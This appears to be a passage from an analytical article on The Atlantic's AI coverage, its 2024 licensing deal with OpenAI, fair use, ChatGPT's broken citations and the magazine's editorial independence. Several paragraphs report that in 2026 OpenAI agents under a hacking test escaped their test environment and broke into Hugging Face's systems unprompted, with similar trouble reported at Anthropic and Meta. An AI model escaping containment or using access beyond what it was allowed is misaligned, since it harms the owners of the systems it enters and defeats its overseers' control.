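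Warzel's main evidence was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that month to mixed reviews. Early users found hallucinations and simple arithmetic mistakes, and he saw the launch as something like an admission that superintelligence was still only a concept. *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had botched the release of an obviously good set of models, and that the versions built to think at length were the best in their class.

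But many others shared Warzel's skepticism. In September, the economist Storm (2025) argued that large language models had reached "peak GenAI" and that more chips would not bring AGI. Wiblin (2026) described how expectations of imminent AGI spread through the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, then swung all the way back in the second half of the year.

### The four claims in late 2026

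The forecast that capabilities would stall has failed. Models descended from o1's approach have proved long-open mathematical problems, and in October 2026 OpenAI published 370 proofs at once, which Fortune (2026) covered under a headline saying that mathematics may never be the same. AI also does much of the leading laboratories' coding. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, as an enormous source of revenue and the tool that is speeding up AI research. This progress refutes Warzel's August 2025 view more thoroughly than his 2024 writing, which mostly argued that the promises were impossible to check. That objection no longer applies to mathematics, because a proof can be inspected and is no less valid if the model failed 10,000 times first.

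Wong's skepticism has held up better. He said a reasoning model could improve at mathematics and code, and warned only that the approach might hit a wall "eventually". His suggestion that o1 could be a step away from general intelligence looks wrong, given how much general-purpose agents now do, though his reason for it still has some force, since nobody can automatically check a poem or a health coach's advice. Bender (2026) still objects that "artificial intelligence" has no precise definition and covers unrelated technologies, an objection that more proofs would not answer.

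The economic figures support a version of the "good enough" argument. yewjin's *Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from a religion* reports that studies of particular tasks find gains of between 14 and 55 percent. Yet in a survey of nearly six thousand executives in four countries, more than 80 percent reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment over three years. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and others who regard AI as a "normal technology" explain this, in Prospect's summary, by distinguishing between what a laboratory invents, the applications people make of it, and its adoption across society. On that view, a model can improve very quickly while offices change slowly. But this explanation concerns the speed of adoption, whereas Warzel had said that the models themselves would disappoint.

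The claim about unreliability still stands, though the typical failure has changed. In 2024 skeptics worried about models that got facts wrong. Models still make such errors, and The Ringer (2026) describes the AI summaries at the top of Google's results as "not always accurate". But the failures that alarmed people in the summer of 2026 came from capable models. OpenAI was testing how well its product could hack when hundreds of its agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Brangham and Norris noted in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that nobody had told the agents to do this, and Anthropic and Meta had similar trouble with their own agents. Better models had not brought the reliability that Altman and Huffington expected, at least not the kind needed when software acts on its own.

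The claim that generative AI is being imposed on people doesn't depend on how capable it is, and events have mostly strengthened it. Google put AI Overviews at the top of its search page in 2024 and added a chatbot-style AI Mode in 2025. In May 2026 it announced what it called the biggest upgrade to its search box in more than 25 years. Google now aims to answer questions itself instead of listing links, according to WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* The Atlantic's *The Entire Internet Is Reverting to Beta* made the same point about email, social media and shopping, where billions of people encounter AI without seeking it out.

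People's use of these features is poor evidence of consent because they are on by default. Google can still cite that use in its defense, and The Ringer agrees that the company has got people to engage with AI Overviews. Salon (2026) reported a Pew Research finding that only 16 percent of Americans expected AI to be positive for society, while 40 percent expected it to be negative. Warzel's own interests have moved toward such concerns. In a May 2026 episode of his podcast *Galaxy Brain*, he and the journalist Chris Hayes discussed how to cope emotionally with the AI boom. Hayes worried that letting AI do his brainstorming would weaken his ability to do it himself, a concern that makes more sense if the tools are good.

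### Self-interest, fear and Wong's change of mind

The claim that talk of superintelligence serves the companies is harder to test because it is ambiguous. If it means that people inside the companies don't believe what they say, the evidence is against it. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". After resigning, Coxon had nothing to sell. It also isn't obvious that fear makes good advertising. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic leader who denied that warnings from people like him were the main cause of the public's hostility to AI, and who had evidently heard suggestions that the company run a more positive marketing campaign.

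The narrower claim that companies benefit from such talk has better support. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. She thinks headlines about machines going rogue suited OpenAI because they shifted the blame to the models and made them look extremely powerful. The heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown that September. MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), whose Japanese title calls the rivals' sudden agreement unnatural, asked whether they wanted to contain a risk or limit the damage to themselves. It attributed the hacking to training that had gone wrong rather than to a model that was too clever.

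Khlaaf may well be right about the precautions, but an agent that breaks into another company because its makers were careless is still dangerous. A more capable agent could do more harm after the same mistake.

Wong's position has changed more than Warzel's, in stages. In 2023 and 2024, he treated catastrophic risk as science fiction or speculation. By August 2025 he took the doomers' concerns more seriously, mainly because chatbots seemed to be driving some users into psychosis and instructing others in self-mutilation. He still did not think the products were necessarily any closer to ending the world. He wrote that they had already "in a sense, gone rogue", which was partly a figure of speech at the time.

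Wong's "It May Be Time to Panic About AI" came out on 12 August 2026, after the OpenAI hacks, and he discussed it five days later on WNYC's *When AI Models Go Rogue*. Even though the title is hedged, it is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that such fears were mostly a distraction from present harms. He still seems suspicious of the companies, since WNYC introduced his reporting as being about the "potentially dangerous mistakes" that some of the biggest had made. Other critics of the industry were also changing their tone. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in the left-wing magazine The Nation, told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

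## The OpenAI licensing deal and editorial independence

From 29 May 2024, Warzel, Wong and Beres were criticising OpenAI while it paid their employer, The Atlantic, to use the magazine's articles. The obvious worry was that the magazine would go easier on the company.

### What the two companies agreed

In its announcement, The Atlantic promised that people could find its articles through ChatGPT, with a credit and a link whenever an answer drew on one. Its product team would get "privileged access" to OpenAI's technology and advise OpenAI on presenting news. The team would also test AI tools on an experimental site called Atlantic Labs. The magazine did not mention training or money.

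Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* reported that OpenAI could also train its models on the archive. Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive and a former editor-in-chief of Wired, gave a fuller account that July in an interview, The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). He described four parts:

- OpenAI may train on Atlantic articles for two years, with some controls on what its models can then output.
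- OpenAI gives the magazine credits to spend on its technology, and might add engineering help. The first Labs tool was a browser extension that suggests related Atlantic stories to people reading other websites.
- OpenAI may include the magazine in a search product, which it had promised but not yet released.
- The magazine can report problems, such as the way ChatGPT links to news sites, and ask OpenAI to fix them.

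Thompson would not disclose the price, citing a nondisclosure agreement. He said the money would matter to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025, but that nobody should count on it for 2026. OpenAI did not guarantee The Atlantic any traffic. Jessica Lessin, who runs the technology news company The Information, wrote in The Atlantic's *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI* (2024) that OpenAI had been offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year, while News Corp's five-year deal was reportedly worth up to $250 million in cash and credits.

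Critics worried that OpenAI would pay for only two years but benefit from the articles indefinitely. Thompson answered that OpenAI had agreed to destroy the magazine's data and would need another deal to use the articles in models built after the term. But a model trained on the articles during the term keeps what it learned from them. A publisher would also struggle to check whether OpenAI had complied because, as Lessin noted, the data sets are vast and inscrutable.

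### What fair use leaves to sell

American courts decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies may copy an article twice, first in full to train a model and then in part when the model quotes or paraphrases it in an answer. A court could find one copy lawful and the other unlawful.

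In The Atlantic's *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI*, Beres asked Anna Bross, the magazine's spokesperson, whether ChatGPT's answers might give away paywalled articles. Bross replied that the deal was "not a syndication license", under which another outlet pays to republish whole articles. She said that OpenAI could not reproduce whole articles or long excerpts, and that its display of the magazine's work "cannot exceed their fair-use rights".

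So OpenAI seems to have gained few new rights to show text to users. It got permission to train on The Atlantic's articles, easier access to new ones, and presumably some assurance that the magazine would not sue. In a passage from 7 June excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), Warzel wrote that executives who had negotiated with OpenAI gave him the impression that the company wanted real-time news for its search tools far more than training data.

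Bross's limit protects the magazine only against uses that go beyond fair use. Thompson's example of bad behaviour by an AI search engine was a 900-word summary of a 901-word story, but a short summary might well be lawful and still satisfy readers who would otherwise have clicked on the link.

### Thompson's reasons, and the Times lawsuit

Thompson believed that AI was coming quickly and that journalism had better odds if publishers took part. Eight days before the deal, Warzel had attacked talk of AI's inevitability, but Thompson planned around it. If people were going to search with chatbots, he wanted the magazine in the results and some say in how those results looked. He did not expect AI search to send the magazine as many readers within three years as Google did in 2024.

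He could take the risk because The Atlantic depended less on search than most publishers did. After ChatGPT appeared, his staff sampled the Google queries that led people to the magazine and asked which ones a perfect chatbot would make unnecessary. They estimated that losing those queries would reduce traffic much more than subscriptions. People who searched for The Atlantic by name would still visit, though someone asking about the meaning of life might stop at the chatbot's answer.

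Thompson said The Atlantic had considered suing OpenAI instead and decided against it. The New York Times had sued after its own negotiations with OpenAI failed, and Axios reported that it was claiming billions in statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. Thompson's interviewer, Nilay Patel, a former copyright lawyer, thought the legal question was "a pure coin flip". Thompson did not give odds, but he expected every publisher to get much more money if the Times won and much less if it lost. A short deal is a reasonable hedge against that uncertainty, since the magazine gets paid either way and can soon negotiate again.

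Thompson claimed that taking OpenAI's money would help the Times. He and Patel based this on fair use law, under which courts consider how a use affects the market for the original work. If publishers routinely sell the right to train on their work, a company that trains without paying deprives them of a sale. Each deal is evidence that such a market exists.

The argument is circular because a publisher loses a fee only if the law entitles it to one, which is what the court has to decide. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, declined to count lost training fees as market harm in authors' cases against Anthropic and Meta. Their rulings do not bind the New York court hearing the Times case, and Thompson himself said that the case would depend on "1000 things that are more important". Low prices could even help OpenAI, because a plaintiff asking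 for billions would not want a jury to hear that its peers had accepted a few million a year.

Thompson also had to guess whether articles would become more or less valuable as training data. Some developers had told him they would soon be able to manage with synthetic data, which models generate. In December, Pachal (2024) reported in *The 'Plummeting' Value of Training Data* that Thompson had explained at a conference why publishers' content had lost value. That decline makes selling early look shrewd, but it also weakens his hope of a better deal when the term ends.

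### Objections inside the magazine

Lessin's essay had appeared on 24 May, five days before the announcement. She told publishers to "have the integrity to say no". Much of her case rested on past failures. News Corp launched The Daily, an iPad newspaper, in 2011 and closed it the next year after reportedly spending $40 million. Publishers made video shows for Facebook, which then cancelled them. She thought the AI deals were worse, because publishers were in effect settling lawsuits they had never filed, and the companies they were settling with made products meant to replace them. A chatbot that gives people the answer removes their reason to read the article, and she expected nobody to click on "a tiny footnote".

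Her history is a persuasive argument against relying on technology companies for growth. It is less clear that waiting would have helped, given what Thompson later said about the price of data. He was not promising a long partnership, and the headline of his interview with Scire (2024), *If it's good for the company now, work with them*, sums up his attitude fairly well.

In an article published on the day of the deal, Beres compared it to a bargain with the devil. In 2016, when Facebook was paying publishers to use its live video service, BuzzFeed staff used it to stream themselves wrapping rubber bands around a watermelon until it exploded. BuzzFeed was then valued at $1.7 billion. By 2024, long after Facebook's payments had ended, it was worth about 6 percent of that.

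Thompson told Beres that publishers' mistake had been betting whole businesses on Facebook, and that The Atlantic would publish the same stories as before. In the Verge interview he compared publishing to a river, with editorial decisions upstream and the search for an audience downstream. Publishers went wrong when they let Facebook's preferences influence what they wrote. This answers the watermelon example well, since OpenAI was paying for articles that the magazine would have run anyway. But Beres also asked what it means for a journalism company to be "complicit" if generative AI destroys the internet as people know it, and editors can't prevent that damage by keeping their stories the same.

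The staff union objected the next day. In NewsGuild of New York's *The Atlantic Union alarmed, demands answers after licensing, product deal with OpenAI* (2024), members said they had learned about the agreement largely from outside sources, and that managers would not answer their questions and referred them to the same reporting. They quoted Lessin's essay and asked why this technology partnership would be different. They wanted to see the terms and question management at an all-staff meeting.

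On 1 August nearly 60 journalists signed a letter to Thompson and Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor in chief. The union's negotiators delivered it during a bargaining session where they sought contract language on AI that would protect jobs, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *We must have a voice in how AI affects our work* (2024). The signatories accepted that AI might have a place at the magazine, but complained that Thompson was discussing the deal openly with reporters while refusing to give his own staff the details. In a letter quoted in Futurism's *At What Cost*, staff also told the two men that "new revelations" about OpenAI had heightened their concerns.

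Patel wondered why nobody gets this angry when publishers license articles to Apple News. He concluded that payment doesn't solve the moral problem, which is partly that AI might replace the people whose work it uses. Thompson agreed. He had found a book he wrote in the training data for one of Meta's models, and said it felt like a kind of violation, but he thought his job as chief executive was to put that feeling aside.

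### The promised links

The deal was supposed to benefit readers by linking them to the original articles. Four weeks after the announcement, Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, reported that ChatGPT was giving broken links for at least ten publications with OpenAI deals, including The Atlantic. It had already found the same problem with links to Business Insider articles. Its reporter mostly asked ChatGPT about prize-winning investigations, which publishers spend the most on and most want people to find.

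ChatGPT could usually name the outlet that had broken a story, but it made mistakes when the reporter asked for the link. It correctly credited The Atlantic with revealing that AI developers were training on a database of copyrighted books, then gave a web address with the right section, year and month but the wrong final words and number. When asked about the magazine's 2019 investigation of the film director Bryan Singer, it dated the article to 2014 and linked to a story about the militant group Boko Haram. The model was probably predicting what an address would look like, just as it predicts any other text.

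Wong ran similar searches, and The Atlantic (2024) published the results on 26 June as "Generative AI Can't Cite Its Sources". When he asked about Donald Trump calling dead soldiers "suckers" and "losers", ChatGPT credited The Atlantic but linked to Yahoo News and other sites that had repeated its story. Wong noted that Google also sends people to copies, and that newspapers copied each other's stories long before the internet. Several researchers told him that chatbots might never cite perfectly. A system can fail to find the right page, and the model can misreport a page the system has found.

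OpenAI told both reporters that the citation features it had promised were still in development. That was a fair defence in June 2024, and Nieman Lab acknowledged that its tests were not a full audit. But the problem continued after OpenAI released ChatGPT search. Columbia University's Tow Center took 200 quotations from 20 publications and asked ChatGPT search to identify their sources. Futurism reported that some answers were entirely right, some entirely wrong and others partly right. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers*, the researchers concluded that no publisher could ensure that ChatGPT displayed its work correctly, with or without a deal. The Atlantic's deal did not give it reliable links in 2024, though these results can't be assumed to hold for later products.

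### Did the deal soften the coverage?

A person has an actual conflict of interest when they must make a decision and have a stake that could distort it, even if they decide well. The conflict is only apparent if they have no such stake but outsiders could reasonably suspect one. Editorial independence separates a publisher's journalists from the influence of its business side, and is meant to keep people with a stake out of editorial decisions.

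At The Atlantic, Thompson had an obvious interest in good relations with OpenAI, but he did not run the newsroom. Beres disclosed in his article that the editorial team did not report to Thompson and that corporate partnerships had no influence on stories. Thompson told Patel that he didn't even know what the magazine would be publishing that day. The announcement also kept Atlantic Labs separate from the editorial team and ruled out using AI to create the magazine's journalism. (Those assurances are missing from OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), an otherwise nearly identical copy, perhaps because OpenAI's readers had less use for them.)

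On this account, the writers' conflict of interest was mostly one of appearance. The company had an actual conflict, because it earned money from OpenAI and also sold readers independent reporting about it. Goldberg reports to the board of directors, which is responsible for both the magazine's finances and its journalism, so the separation between business and editorial ends there.

The published articles are better evidence of editorial independence than the assurances. Before the deal, the magazine had run Hao and Warzel's reporting on the 2023 board crisis and Warzel's article about Johansson, both critical of OpenAI. If the deal had softened the coverage, later articles should have relied less on OpenAI's dissenters or blamed the industry in general rather than OpenAI. But Wong's "OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now" came out a week after the announcement and quoted one of those dissenters,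 William Saunders, criticizing the company.

Wong's article on citations is even stronger evidence against the idea that the deal softened The Atlantic's coverage. He tested the main thing his employer had told readers they would get, found that it did not work, and disclosed the partnership in the article. He described the deals as "tech companies paying to preempt legal battles and bad PR".

Wong's relatively respectful article about o1 in December 2024 and Warzel's 2025 article admitting that AI was helpful for coding were both still critical. They could be read as signs of softening, but a simpler explanation is that the models had improved. The reporting that Wong discussed on WNYC in August 2026 was also critical.

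This comparison covers only a few prominent articles by writers who already distrusted OpenAI. OpenAI gave them plenty of new material that summer, so the coverage might have been harsher without the deal. The comparison also can't show which stories editors never commissioned or which paragraphs someone cut. Journalists may also have felt they had to prove their independence, in which case the deal would have made the coverage harsher. Comparing The Atlantic with similar magazines that had refused OpenAI's money would address some of these problems, though only drafts and internal messages could reveal stories that were dropped early.

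The union's complaints provide weak evidence against hidden interference. Its members had access to the newsroom, were angry about the deal and were in contract talks, so they had good reason to publicise any interference. Their May statement and the union's account of the August letter concern secrecy, consent and jobs, and neither includes an accusation that anyone blocked or softened an article about OpenAI. People do not always know why an editor turned down their idea, but someone would probably have mentioned any crude pressure.

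### After the first two years

OpenAI's right to train new models on Atlantic articles lasted until about the end of May 2026, unless the companies extended it. That September, Thompson discussed what the deal "has and hasn't delivered" in *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, an episode of Channels with Peter Kafka. By then the magazine had 1.6 million subscribers, up from just over a million when it signed the deal, and was still profitable. Subscriptions already provided most of its revenue in 2024, so its growth is weak evidence for or against the deal.

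The OpenAI deal left The Atlantic free to sue other AI companies. Thompson had told Patel that the magazine might still sue "every other large language model company". In February 2025 it joined Condé Nast, Vox Media and other publishers in a copyright suit against Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

The next dispute over independence was about Thompson's own podcast, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, which grew out of his daily LinkedIn videos and included Altman as a guest. In October 2026, *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* (Tani, 2026) reported that the podcast had caused friction between Thompson and Goldberg. According to passages quoted in *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era* (Owens, 2026), staff complained that Thompson's bookings were undercutting the newsroom's own efforts, whether or not he meant them to.

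Owens, who writes a newsletter about the media business, thought the podcast was harmless. Thompson makes it outside the newsroom and says so at the start of each episode, and the sponsorship money goes to the company. Owens also noted that Thompson has no influence over what the magazine prints. But the staff's complaint doesn't depend on such influence. Altman can give a limited number of interviews, and he may prefer the executive whose company licensed its archive to OpenAI over a reporter like Warzel, who wrote about vaporware after their last conversation.
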